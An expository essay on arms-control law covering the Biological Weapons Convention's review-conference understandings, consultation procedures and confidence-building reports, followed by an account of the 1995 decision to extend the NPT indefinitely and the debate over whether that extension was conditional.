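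The parties said more about terrorism after learning that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to develop biological weapons. In 1996 they said that governments should consider how to stop individuals and groups from acquiring agents through transfers. In 2011 they called for "effective national export controls". These two statements are mostly guidance on carrying out Article III, while their earlier statement interprets the article itself.

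Article IV obliges each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. It does not list the measures, so the parties have listed some in their declarations. In 1991 they called on governments to act if they had not yet done so, giving criminal law as an example, and stressed the physical protection of laboratories. They also invited governments to apply their laws to citizens abroad, where their constitutions allow it. In 1996 they added the need to exclude terrorist and criminal use. The 2011 declaration also covers "legal persons", which include companies, and mentions codes of conduct for scientists.

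The review conferences' declarations mostly use soft verbs, such as "invites", "encourages" and "notes the value of", so a party without a code of conduct is not in breach of anything. But a party with no law against biological weapons is probably in breach of Article IV itself, and the declarations help to show why.

Under Article VII, the parties promise to assist any party that asks for help if the Security Council decides that a violation of the convention has exposed that party to danger. A permanent member could veto that decision while people were falling ill. *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (The Trench, 2018) describes the article as one of the convention's more obscure provisions, which the parties hardly looked at for decades.

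By 1991 the states parties had agreed that governments "could" provide emergency assistance while the Security Council was still considering the matter. This creates no duty, and governments were always free to help one another, but it means that no government can use Article VII as an excuse for waiting.

The Article VII section grew from five paragraphs in 1996 to nine in 2011. One of the new paragraphs concerns attacks by "anyone", including terrorists with no government behind them. The article itself covers only danger from a violation of the convention, which only a party can commit. The parties were careful to take note only of governments' "willingness" to help "where appropriate", without declaring that Article VII covers such attacks. They returned to assistance in 2016, after an Ebola epidemic, according to Revill and colleagues.

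### How Article V became a procedure

Article V commits the parties "to consult one another and to cooperate" in solving problems with the convention, but it sets no deadline and does not say who should call a meeting. These gaps mattered early on, when anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the United States suspected a weapons facility was the source. Delegates at the 1980 review conference managed to adopt a declaration by putting off the specific accusations until afterwards.

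According to a 2018 United Nations background paper, the consultative mechanism dates from the first review conference, and the parties worked out the role and format of consultative meetings at the second, in 1986. By then, the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. In 1991 the parties added practical rules for consultative meetings.

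Under those rules, a government sends its request to the depositaries, who must inform all parties immediately. They convene an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements, and the formal meeting must begin within 60 days of the request. Participating governments share the costs on a scale based on their UN contributions. They can consider any problem with the convention, ask technical experts to help clarify it and start procedures at the United Nations, including a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. They make decisions the same way a review conference does. An accused government must give the others "a specific, timely response", but the meeting cannot send inspectors to that government's laboratories.

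In 1996 the parties noted that nobody had yet used the procedure. Cuba did so the following year. It accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from an aircraft flying over Cuba in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke, to signal the plane's position to a Cuban airliner. The parties met in Geneva in August 1997 under a British chairman, Ian Soutar, and governments then sent in their assessments. That December Soutar reported that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed.

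The second case came in 2022, when Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, alleged that Ukrainian public health laboratories with American support were violating Article I. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), an interview study of how governments see international cooperation under the convention, Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did legitimate health work, which they had documented publicly for years, and that Russia was spreading disinformation about its invasion. The parties met in August and September but reached no consensus on the allegations.

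Russia then lodged the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of investigation. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution had too few votes in favour to pass even without the three vetoes.

The procedure guarantees that an accusation will be heard, because under the 1991 text the depositaries "shall" convene the meeting. None of them could refuse, although in both cases the United States was one of the accused and also one of the three depositaries. In 2022 the accuser was a depositary too. The meeting may still not establish whether the accusation is true, because the accused government takes part in the decision and nobody can collect samples without its permission.

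It also played no part in the worst known violation. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party and a depositary, as President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. The 1991 declaration mentions only that "some States parties" had grave doubts about compliance "in certain cases". The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Moscow. Governments with good evidence may prefer private talks, since a public meeting can expose their intelligence sources and still end without a finding.

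### Article X and the right to refuse a sale

At the 2022 meeting, several governments defended the Ukrainian laboratories as examples of what Article X is for. The article gives the parties a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and requires them to carry out the convention without hampering one another's economic development. The Soviet Union's allies introduced the idea in 1971, in language close to the NPT's, and non-aligned countries strengthened it. It caused little controversy at first.

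Article III's ban on helping anyone acquire biological weapons can conflict with Article X's commitment to share equipment for peaceful purposes. Suppose a company wants to sell a large fermenter to a laboratory abroad, and its government suspects that the laboratory will use it for weapons. Allowing the sale could help someone make weapons, but refusing it on a mistaken suspicion would deny another party equipment for making vaccines.

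Exporting countries want to keep this decision for themselves because they would breach Article III by getting it wrong, and because the BWC has no inspectors to check how a buyer uses the machine. Many of them coordinate their controls in the Australia Group, which had 43 participants in 2021. They maintain that they do not block legitimate trade and that they give a great deal of assistance.

Cuba, Iran and Venezuela often lead the opposing side. They argue that sanctions and export controls block medical and biological supplies and so violate Article X. Iran's Foreign Ministry describes the article as the "legal guarantor" of access to technology. In the 1990s some governments called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties, and others wanted a body that could rule on refused transfers.

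Allowing free trade between all parties would mean accepting membership as proof of good behaviour, which the Soviet programme shows it is not. The complaint about refusals is harder to dismiss, because an exporter that says it blocks only dangerous sales decides for itself which sales are dangerous, and a buyer with a legitimate purpose has nowhere to appeal.

The additional understandings have not settled the dispute over export controls. In 2011 the parties called for effective export controls in one paragraph and, in the next, repeated that nobody should use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers. Each side can cite the paragraph that supports its position. Both paragraphs are consistent with the treaty, but neither establishes who decides whether a particular purpose is peaceful.

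Wording from earlier review conferences can still help delegates make progress. In August 2026 a small group led by India and Norway was working on sanctions and transfers, which CBW Events describes as probably the most difficult issue before the working group. Delegates provisionally agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions, except for one of its two sub-paragraphs, after the drafters rewrote it to recall what earlier conferences had said. Governments accepted the text partly because it added no new commitments.

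### Ambiguous words and missing declarations

Another old text caused confusion at the same session. In 2011 the parties had encouraged governments to report "at least biannually" on what they do under Article X, and they repeated the phrase in 2016. In English, "biannually" can mean twice a year or once every two years. Delegates who had been at the conferences remembered that the parties meant every two years. CBW Events reports that the other five official language versions all confirmed this, as did a 2018 support unit paper on how governments had been reporting.

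This mistake was harmless, since the reports are voluntary and *BWC Article X* counts only 39 of them, from twelve parties, the European Union and a partnership against the spread of weapons. But the wording had stood for fifteen years, even though delegates went through the text again in 2016. If the same wording had appeared in a rule about inspections, a government could have used it to delay an inspection for two years.

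A more serious problem arises when a conference adopts no article-by-article declaration. On 7 December 2001 the conference president, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, told reporters that the draft declaration was 95% ready. The conference then suspended its work for a year over a separate dispute about the inspection protocol, and in 2002 the parties agreed only on a programme of annual meetings. In 2022 they again adopted decisions for the future without a declaration, so the latest agreed readings of the convention date from 2016.

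The parties have mostly treated the older understandings as still in force. In 2011, after the gap in 2002, they affirmed that the consultation procedures of 1986 and 1991 "remain valid", and in 2022 they held a meeting under those procedures. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that in 2016 the parties instructed the next conference to take account of recommendations from "previous review conferences", not just the latest one. Treaty law supports this view, since an agreed interpretation has no expiry date and one party cannot withdraw it alone.

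The doubts arise because the parties repeat so much. If they reaffirm a sentence five times and then leave it out, a government can suggest that they changed their minds. Pearson and Sims worried about this in 2002 and urged delegates to restore a sentence from 1996 that the 2001 draft had omitted, which recognised that the purposes of the convention include a ban on use. The 2011 declaration also omits it, but in this case the loss is small because the parties kept the firmer statement under Article I.

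Recommendations weaken more easily than interpretations without follow-up. The meaning of "components" stays the same whether or not a later conference mentions it, but a request to report or to train scientists loses force when nobody asks governments how they have responded.

When a review conference adopts no final declaration, the clearest loss is the new text, which never takes effect. By December 2001 delegates had provisionally agreed that Article I covers weapons that spread disease through living carriers, such as insects, and had agreed three new paragraphs under Article III, including one on keeping materials from terrorists. Someone had sent anthrax through the American mail two months earlier. None of this wording became an additional understanding in 2001 or 2002, because delegates had agreed each paragraph on the assumption that they would adopt the whole declaration.

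## Confidence-building measures under the Biological Weapons Convention

At a review conference in 1986, the BWC's parties agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), on laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters. The convention does not mention such an exchange, and no legislature had to ratify the agreement. The parties cited Article V, on consultation, and Article X, on peaceful cooperation. They agreed that governments "are to implement" the measures to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

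### From a declaration to a set of forms

The 1986 declaration outlined what governments should exchange but not how. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), experts from 39 parties met for two weeks in spring 1987 to work out the procedures. They wrote standard forms and asked for the first reports by 15 October 1987. After that, reports were due every 15 April and covered the previous calendar year. The exchange was therefore running about a year after the conference, although the parties had not settled who would pay for it.

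The first reports covered high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, the publication of research and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the parties added biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. They did not change the forms in 1996, possibly because negotiators were considering whether to include the reports in an inspection protocol. Those negotiations collapsed in 2001. In 2006 the parties could not agree on new forms, but they asked each government to name a contact point and told the new support unit to send reminders. In 2011 they simplified the forms and dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists. They have not changed the forms since.

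| Form | What a government declares | Since |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cover sheet) | Whether it has nothing to declare, or nothing new, on each subject | 1991 |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories that handle dangerous agents under very high safety standards, or that specialise in permitted work directly related to the convention | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence research and development programmes | 1991 |
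| B | Outbreaks of disease, or similar events caused by toxins, that seem to depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research and others to use it | 1986 |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures that carry out the convention | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive research and development programmes | 1991 |
| G | Facilities that produce vaccines | 1991 |

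Governments have pointed out several gaps in the forms. Form A does not make clear that it covers civilian biodefence programmes as well as military ones. Form E has no question about what a law does, so a government can name a statute without explaining it. Form G covers vaccines for people but not for animals, and it can leave out a plant that only a foreign regulator has licensed. Governments also fill in the cover sheet in different ways, which makes it hard for the support unit to produce accurate statistics.

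### Who reports

| Years | Reports received each year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | 17, 21, 19, 29 |
| 1991–1995 | 43, 42, 39, 42, 51 |
| 1996–2000 | 52, 46, 41, 38, 40 |
| 2001–2005 | 41, 41, 35, 43, 52 |
| 2006–2010 | 58, 66, 63, 67, 71 |
| 2011–2015 | 69, 69, 65, 72, 73 |
| 2016–2021 | 83, 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |
| 2023–2025 | 106, 113, 102 (by mid-August 2025) |

The figures up to 2021 come from the support unit, and the total for 2023 comes from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, gave the last two figures at a meeting in August 2025 (transcript in United Nations 2025). He expected the final count for 2025 to set another record. Nine parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, reported every year from 1987 to 2021.

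The number of reports fell to 35 in 2003, the lowest since 1990, after the review conference of 2001–02 ended without any decision on them. It began to recover before the support unit existed, so the unit's reminders cannot explain the whole rise. They probably helped, because until 2006 the UN had no explicit authority to follow up on late reports. Since 2022 the unit has run 55 training events for people from 145 parties. The number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Voluntary contributions paid for most of this work, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the contributions stopped.

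Each government decides whether to publish its report or restrict it to other parties, who need a password to read it. Governments published 35 to 40 per cent of the reports between 2017 and 2021 and about 35 per cent in 2025, so the published share has not risen even though more governments now report.

### Does a government have to report?

Governments disagree about whether they are obliged to submit confidence-building reports. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) describes an argument at the August 2025 meeting between those who called the reports completely voluntary and those who called them politically binding, with some obligation to take part. Several delegations wanted to end the argument by making the reports mandatory, which suggests they did not think the reports already were.

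It can be argued that the parties have a legal duty to submit the yearly reports. Under the 1986 decision, they "are to implement" the measures, which is firmer wording than "encourages", and Article V already obliges them to cooperate in solving problems. If they all agreed in 1986 that yearly reports were part of that cooperation, a lawyer could call the decision a subsequent agreement on how to apply the article.

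However, Article V concerns problems that have arisen, while the reports are due even when there are none. Later conferences also used softer language. They "urged" governments to report in 1991 and "called upon" them to do so in 2011. Fewer than half the parties reported in any year before 2021, and the conferences responded by offering help. If reporting were a legal duty, most parties would have been in breach for most of the 34 years before 2021. The reports are better described as a political commitment.

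The support unit has received little information on why governments do not report. Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that small states mainly lack technical capacity, not political will. Officials from several countries have told the unit that they have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation for North Korea, which had submitted only one report by 2021, in 1990.

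### Reports that nobody could check

The Soviet Union submitted confidence-building reports every year from 1987 to 1991, while it was running its secret biological weapons programme. The reports did not stop the programme or force Moscow to admit to it.

The early forms made it easy for governments to hide weapons work. Form A covered laboratories doing permitted work, so a government could omit a weapons laboratory and still claim to have completed the form. It could also list the laboratory but describe only its vaccine research. No form covered weapons programmes, and the UN office that collected the reports passed them on unchanged.

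The parties added Form F in 1991, and the first reports to include it were due in April 1992. Russia has reported every year since, but Form F is a government's own account of its past. If a government names ten former weapons sites, other governments cannot tell from the form whether there were ten or twenty, and they have no right to visit the sites.

A government that files a false report takes some risk. Another government may be able to compare the declaration with satellite images or a defector's testimony, and a written lie is harder to explain away than a failure to report. But this check helps only governments that already have good intelligence.

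The reports are more useful for raising questions about facilities that states are not hiding. At the August 2025 meeting, Belarus asked about Biocity, a biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania with a high-containment laboratory, and said it hoped Lithuania would provide the information through its reports. Lithuania could declare the laboratory's purpose and the work done there, but this would not prove that the laboratory does nothing else.

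*BWC confidence building measures*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes concerns about the completeness and accuracy of the reports, as well as low participation, restricted access and a lack of analysis. These concerns are a reason for caution, but they do not establish how many reports are wrong. Measuring that would require comparing the reports with independent evidence, and the support unit has no mandate to analyse their content.

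The unit treats other information from governments similarly. For the 2011 review conference, 36 parties described how they were complying with the convention. Pearson and Sims note in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference* that the secretariat compiled these accounts without comment or analysis.

Governments could analyse the reports themselves, but few of the officials who prepare them seem to read other countries' reports regularly. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit surveyed about 60 national contact points. Of those who answered, 29 per cent never looked at other countries' reports, 30 per cent hardly ever did, 34 per cent did sometimes and 7 per cent did regularly. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative, and intelligence analysts may read the reports more closely. In the same survey, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the reports collectively, which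 the parties do not do now.

### False comfort or useful housekeeping?

Critics can argue that weak reporting is worse than none, because a completed form looks like evidence of good behaviour. A government with a secret programme would benefit from that impression. For example, at a meeting in August 2025, Feakes told delegates that the reports were not designed for assessing compliance, but Japan later said that they provide "transparent evidence of each party's compliance".

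Another worry is that work on the reports takes the place of work on inspections. Algeria, Iran and the African Group supported the reports at that meeting but stressed that the reports are no substitute for a binding agreement on verification. Switzerland replied that improving the reports and pursuing verification reinforce each other, and that nobody knows how long an agreement on verification would take. It suggested that some of the reports could eventually become legally binding declarations.

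The main defence of the reports is that preparing them helps the government itself. CBW Events points out that collecting the information tests whether a government knows about all the relevant activities under its control. It also brings together ministries that do not normally discuss the convention, and can show where they need training or help. An official filling in Form E may discover that the country lacks the law against biological weapons that Article IV requires. Another may be unable to get a list of laboratories from the health ministry, a problem that matters well beyond the report.

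This defence is convincing for a government that wants to comply but has weak administration, which probably describes many of the newcomers. It does not address the Soviet case, where the government knew about its laboratories and concealed them. The reports can give false comfort when people treat them as proof of compliance, but abolishing them would not reveal any hidden programme. Publishing more of them would help, because outside scientists could then look for contradictions that busy officials miss.

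### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Any attempt to improve the forms has to balance detail against participation, because a longer form gives other governments more to examine but can discourage understaffed ministries from replying. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a government first submits the forms it can manage and adds the others later. Several delegations supported this at the August 2025 meeting, as long as full reports remained the aim.

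Russia proposed adding a part to Form A for military medical and biological activities that a government carries out in other countries, and expanding Form G to cover animal vaccines. The Form G proposal had a chance of wider support, since the United Kingdom also favoured expanding that form. The Form A proposal was harder to separate from Russia's 2022 accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, although the support unit lists the same idea among proposals from 2018 to 2020.

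A reasonable argument for the new form is that a government could otherwise move sensitive military research abroad and leave it out of its own report. But the form would require governments to decide which activities count as military. If the United States declared its support for Ukrainian public health laboratories on it, it would seem to accept Russia's description of them, but if it left them out, Russia could accuse it of concealment.

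The talks took place in a working group that the 2022 review conference had set up to strengthen the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair circulated that October, did not choose between proposals. It called for a review of the forms to begin at the 2027 review conference and for another in every five-year cycle after that. The review would consider changes "including but not limited to the proposals already made". The draft also included a request for the support unit to compile factual information from the reports to help governments identify trends, and it encouraged voluntary transparency measures, which could include laboratory visits. Iran had already argued in August that a new procedure for updating the forms was unnecessary and that the unit should not use open sources.

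By February 2026 the dispute had shifted to whether the text should list earlier proposals. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports strong opposition to listing the proposals on voluntary transparency. Some delegations then insisted that the text list proposals on both subjects or on neither. Facilitators from Switzerland and Peru could not resolve the disagreement.

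When the group met again in August 2026, Russia pressed for a commitment to consider the proposals governments had already made, according to CBW Events. On the last morning, 21 August, Peru presented a compromise, which the United Nations recorded. The text kept the wording delegates had already accepted and mentioned what each side wanted, adding a reference to one proposal for changing the reports, probably Russia's, and a closing passage on voluntary transparency measures. The United States and Iran both asked for more time.

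That afternoon Australia also asked for time, because its small delegation had been unable to attend all the parallel meetings, but it soon sent word that it had no objection. The United Nations transcript shows that the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, declared paragraph 13 agreed. The agreement is provisional until the working group adopts its whole report, which it is due to attempt at a final session opening on 7 December 2026. Even then, governments would keep using the 2011 forms until a review conference agreed to change them.

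## The 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely

In May 1995 the NPT's parties made the treaty permanent. The decision legally bound all of them because the treaty had given a conference the power to make it, whereas most conference texts carry political weight at best or help lawyers interpret a treaty. On the same day the parties adopted promises on disarmament and the Middle East, and they have argued ever since about whether the treaty's permanence depends on those promises.

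### The choices under Article X(2)

The negotiators of 1968 gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years. Article X(2) called for a conference at the end of that term to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision required a majority of all parties (90 of 178 in 1995) but not ratification. The article did not explain how one period would follow another, so governments devised several schemes.

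| Option | Supporters in 1995 | What would happen after another 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Canada and 110 other sponsors | Nothing: the treaty stays in force |
| Indefinite extension with a list of recommended goals | Mexico | Nothing: the treaty stays in force |
| One fixed period | Nigeria, at first | The treaty ends |
| 25 years, then another extension conference | Venezuela | The new conference decides, though the treaty did not clearly authorise one |
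| Rolling periods with automatic renewal | Indonesia and 13 other sponsors | A new period begins unless a majority votes against it |
| Rolling periods with a positive vote | South Africa set out this option before the conference | The treaty ends unless a majority votes to renew it |

The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and most of their allies wanted an indefinite extension. A government that gives up nuclear weapons wants its neighbours' promises to last as long as its own, and an end date would encourage governments to prepare for the treaty to expire. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, writes in his account of it, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (UNIDIR, 2023), that he saw little hope for disarmament in a world where more and more countries were acquiring nuclear weapons. He personally preferred rolling 25-year terms with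 automatic renewal, though.

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, feared that a permanent treaty would leave the nuclear-weapon states with no reason to disarm. Malaysia's delegate pointed out that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970, according to the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Egypt objected that an indefinite extension would bind the Arab states forever while Israel, which had nuclear facilities closed to inspectors, remained outside the treaty.

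The more than 100 non-aligned states could probably have defeated any option they opposed together. Their ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, in late April, when the conference was already in its second week, but could not agree. Only a small group, including Iran, Malaysia and North Korea, therefore supported Indonesia's proposal for rolling terms, according to a news report in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, think the proposal might have won wider support if the movement's leaders had put it forward months earlier.

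### How Dhanapala assembled the package

The central idea came from South Africa, which had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026), written by one of the country's delegates, describes how the government reached its position. At a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April 1995, the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki thought the treaty too important to risk and decided to support an indefinite extension, accompanied by a set of principles that would have moral weight without endangering the treaty. Du Preez and a colleague, Peter Goosen, had to develop the principles overnight. Nzo presented the plan in New York on 19 April and called the principles a "yardstick" for measuring what governments had achieved.

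Dhanapala had watched the 1990 review conference collapse. He told the scholar Michal Onderco in an interview that he wanted consensus "rather than a divided house". A narrow vote would have shown that much of the membership doubted the treaty. He consulted 25 governments privately, including all five nuclear-weapon states and their main critics. He asked South Africa to draft one text on principles and another on the review process. Germany contributed an outline of the new review meetings. Indonesia asked for concrete objectives as well as principles, and for cross-references linking the texts. Dhanapala discussed the wording of the extension only after the group had largely settled the other two texts, so governments that disliked the idea of a permanent treaty could see what they would get for accepting it.

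On 5 May Canada presented a one-sentence proposal for indefinite extension with 103 sponsors, already a majority. But the parties had never settled how to vote. Western governments wanted an open ballot, while the non-aligned states wanted a secret one to protect their members from pressure. Dhanapala avoided the problem by drafting a decision that the treaty would continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that option. His earlier draft had begun "Decides, by consensus", but he removed "by consensus" because some governments accepted that there was a majority without being part of it.

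A few delegates doubted that a majority really supported indefinite extension. Malaysia said that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Du Preez reports that many sponsors of Canada's proposal had no instructions from their capitals, and that two advocacy groups counted only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension. Rauf, who was in the Canadian delegation, and Johnson write that Canada held sponsors' meetings on 10 and 11 May, partly to prepare for a vote, and that more than 90 delegations attended each. The majority would probably have held in an open ballot. The outcome of a secret ballot is harder to judge, and both accounts come from people whose governments had a stake in the answer.

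A dispute over the Middle East nearly undid the agreement. On 9 May fourteen Arab states introduced a resolution that named Israel, but the United States refused to accept the reference. The compromise called on all states in the region "without exception" to join the treaty. When the Arab states declined to sponsor this milder text, Dhanapala persuaded the three depositary governments, the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, to sponsor it. Although the resolution no longer named Israel, it gave the Arab states the public backing of those three governments.

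The conference adopted all four texts without a vote on 11 May:

- *Decision 1*, NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Strengthening the Review Process for the Treaty* (1995), widened the job of the preparatory meetings, which had dealt mainly with procedure. They would now discuss how to carry out the treaty and make recommendations to the review conference.
- *Decision 2* listed twenty principles and objectives. Its programme on disarmament called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, immediate negotiations to ban the production of fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.
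- *Decision 3* extended the treaty indefinitely.
- The *Resolution on the Middle East* called for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them.

Diplomats called the result "indefinite extension plus" or "permanence with accountability", according to the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute. The next day the same delegates failed to agree on a final declaration, mostly because they disagreed about disarmament. Dhanapala argues that they failed because the non-aligned states had already compromised enough and the nuclear-weapon states, having secured the extension, had little reason to offer more.

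### What became of the promises

The test ban was the only disarmament measure with a deadline, which governments met. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, after India had blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. All five nuclear-weapon states signed it that month. The treaty has not taken effect because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that President Donald Trump has threatened to resume nuclear testing.

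Decision 2 also asked the nuclear-weapon states for "utmost restraint" until the ban took effect. China exploded a nuclear device four days after the parties adopted the decision. France announced a new series of tests in June and carried out six by the following January. The Acronym Institute (1995), a disarmament research group, reported that France claimed it needed the tests in order to sign the ban. Both countries stopped testing in 1996.

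Negotiations on a fissile material ban have made no progress. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate in March 1995, but it did not set up a negotiating committee until August 1998, and the committee lapsed within weeks. Governments disagree over whether a ban should cover existing stocks as well as future production. Pakistan, which has less material than India, has blocked talks for years over this issue. Because the Conference works by consensus and Pakistan is not an NPT party, the NPT's parties had promised something that an outsider could veto. They avoided the same difficulty with the test ban by taking a finished text to the General Assembly, but there has been no such text for fissile material.

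In the Middle East, Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates joined the NPT within about two years, leaving Israel as the only state in the region outside the treaty, but there was no progress on the zone itself. In 1998 a preparatory meeting ended in deadlock, ostensibly because the United States and Egypt disagreed about the status of the resolution. The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) argues that disputes over disarmament and procedure would have made the meeting fail anyway.

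To implement the resolution, the 2010 review conference agreed that the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors would convene a conference on the zone in 2012, attended by all states of the region. They appointed a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, to prepare it, but in November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place as planned. Israel and several Arab states later held informal talks in Switzerland without agreeing on an agenda, and the dispute caused the 2015 review conference to fail. The Arab states then turned to the General Assembly, which decided in 2018 that the Secretary-General should convene a conference every year until it produced a treaty. The first session met in New York in November 2019, but Israel and the United States did not attend, and there is still no treaty. Moving to the General Assembly meant that no state could veto the conference,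 but a zone without Israel would not achieve what the Arab states had sought in 1995.

Other parts of Decision 2 were carried out more fully. Southeast Asian states signed a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in December 1995, and 43 African states signed another in April 1996. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in countries that accept them. Decision 2 also called for new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states to require IAEA safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear material, but Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, note that many suppliers ignored this condition after the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear trade with India. Many of those suppliers were non-nuclear-weapon states, so the mixed record is not limited to the nuclear powers.

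### Was the extension conditional?

Shortly after the conference adopted the package, Iran's delegate described the result as "the conditional indefinite extension". The argument for this description has four premises:

1. The parties adopted the extension together with the other decisions, and its text refers to them.
2. Many governments would not have accepted permanence without those decisions.
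3. Those governments therefore gave up the right to end the treaty in exchange for the promises.
4. The nuclear-weapon states have not kept the promises.

Some people conclude that the extension can lose its legal force, while others make the political argument that the nuclear-weapon states have broken faith with the countries that conceded a permanent treaty.

The first premise is correct. The preamble to Decision 3 emphasises the decisions on the review process and on principles, and Dhanapala included this reference to record the context. The second premise is plausible. Rauf and Johnson estimate that those two decisions led perhaps a third of the parties to accept indefinite extension without a vote.

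The third premise is weaker, because the extension needed only a majority and would have passed even if a third of the parties had voted against it. Many of the remaining parties wanted a permanent treaty for their own security and would have supported it without any promises. But some supporters did link the extension to the promises. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland delayed sponsoring Canada's proposal because they feared it would pre-empt the negotiations on principles. Many governments therefore treated the extension as part of an exchange, although it probably did not depend on one.

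The fourth premise is partly true. The test-ban negotiations finished on time, and the United States and Russia made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals after 1995. But the fissile material treaty and the Middle East zone do not exist. Since New START expired in February 2026, no agreement has limited the American and Russian arsenals, for the first time since 1972. Kimball reports that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating new limits.

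Even if all four premises were true, the legal conclusion would not follow. The operative sentence of the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) says that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely", with no exception. A government's reason for agreeing to something is not a condition of the agreement unless the parties make it one. Dhanapala, who wrote the text, called Decision 3 legally binding and the other two decisions "politically-binding". The parties also did not name anyone who could declare that the promises had failed. A lapse would also release every non-nuclear-weapon state from its promise not to build nuclear weapons, an outcome most critics of the nuclear powers would strongly oppose. North Korea relied on the treaty's withdrawal clause when it announced its departure in 2003.

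Decision 2 is more useful to lawyers as evidence of what the treaty requires. It describes the three disarmament measures as "important in the full realization and effective implementation of article VI". Calling the measures important does not make them compulsory, but all the parties accepted this wording, so a nuclear-weapon state could hardly argue that a test ban is unrelated to its duty to negotiate.

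The political conclusion is much stronger. Thomas Graham, who led the American effort, described the extension as "without conditions", according to the PIR Center. But he also wrote, in a passage that UNIDIR reproduces, that failure to meet the obligations in Decision 2, especially on reducing weapons, would endanger the treaty's permanent status. The two statements are consistent because a government can still have obligations to those who trusted it, even when no legal condition binds it.

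Defenders of the nuclear-weapon states can argue that these states promised "determined pursuit" of reductions, without numbers or dates, and that Pakistan and Israel obstructed other goals. This argument is fair on fissile material but less convincing on the test ban, which the United States and China are free to ratify, and on the Middle East, where the United States sponsored the resolution and then did not attend the UN conference.

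Another objection is that powerful states imposed the extension, so there was no bargain to break. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* argues that American dominance after the Cold War allowed Washington to entrench a regime that many considered unjust. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, acknowledged in an interview that powerful countries had applied pressure. But this pressure strengthens the complaint, because governments that gave way to it, and then did not get even what they had been promised to soften it, have less reason to consider the matter settled.

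### Lost leverage and the alternative of rolling terms

Critics of the extension say that the non-nuclear-weapon states permanently gave up their leverage. The deadline does seem to have helped these states. Shortly before the conference, the United Kingdom and France dropped their demand for a right to conduct safety tests under the test ban, and the Security Council adopted a resolution on protecting non-nuclear-weapon states against nuclear attack. The Chinese and French tests came soon after the deadline passed. The timing does not prove a connection, since both governments may have planned the tests anyway, but the nuclear powers clearly tried to win votes before the decision.

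Non-nuclear-weapon states kept some leverage after the extension. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states accepted 13 disarmament steps even though the treaty no longer faced expiry. Non-nuclear-weapon states can still refuse to join a consensus, resist tighter inspections or, under Article X(1), leave the treaty on three months' notice. Dhanapala calls mass withdrawal over disarmament "the nightmare". Like mass withdrawal, letting the treaty expire would have freed a country's neighbours to build nuclear weapons, so the threat was credible only from governments that resented the nuclear powers more than they feared their neighbours.

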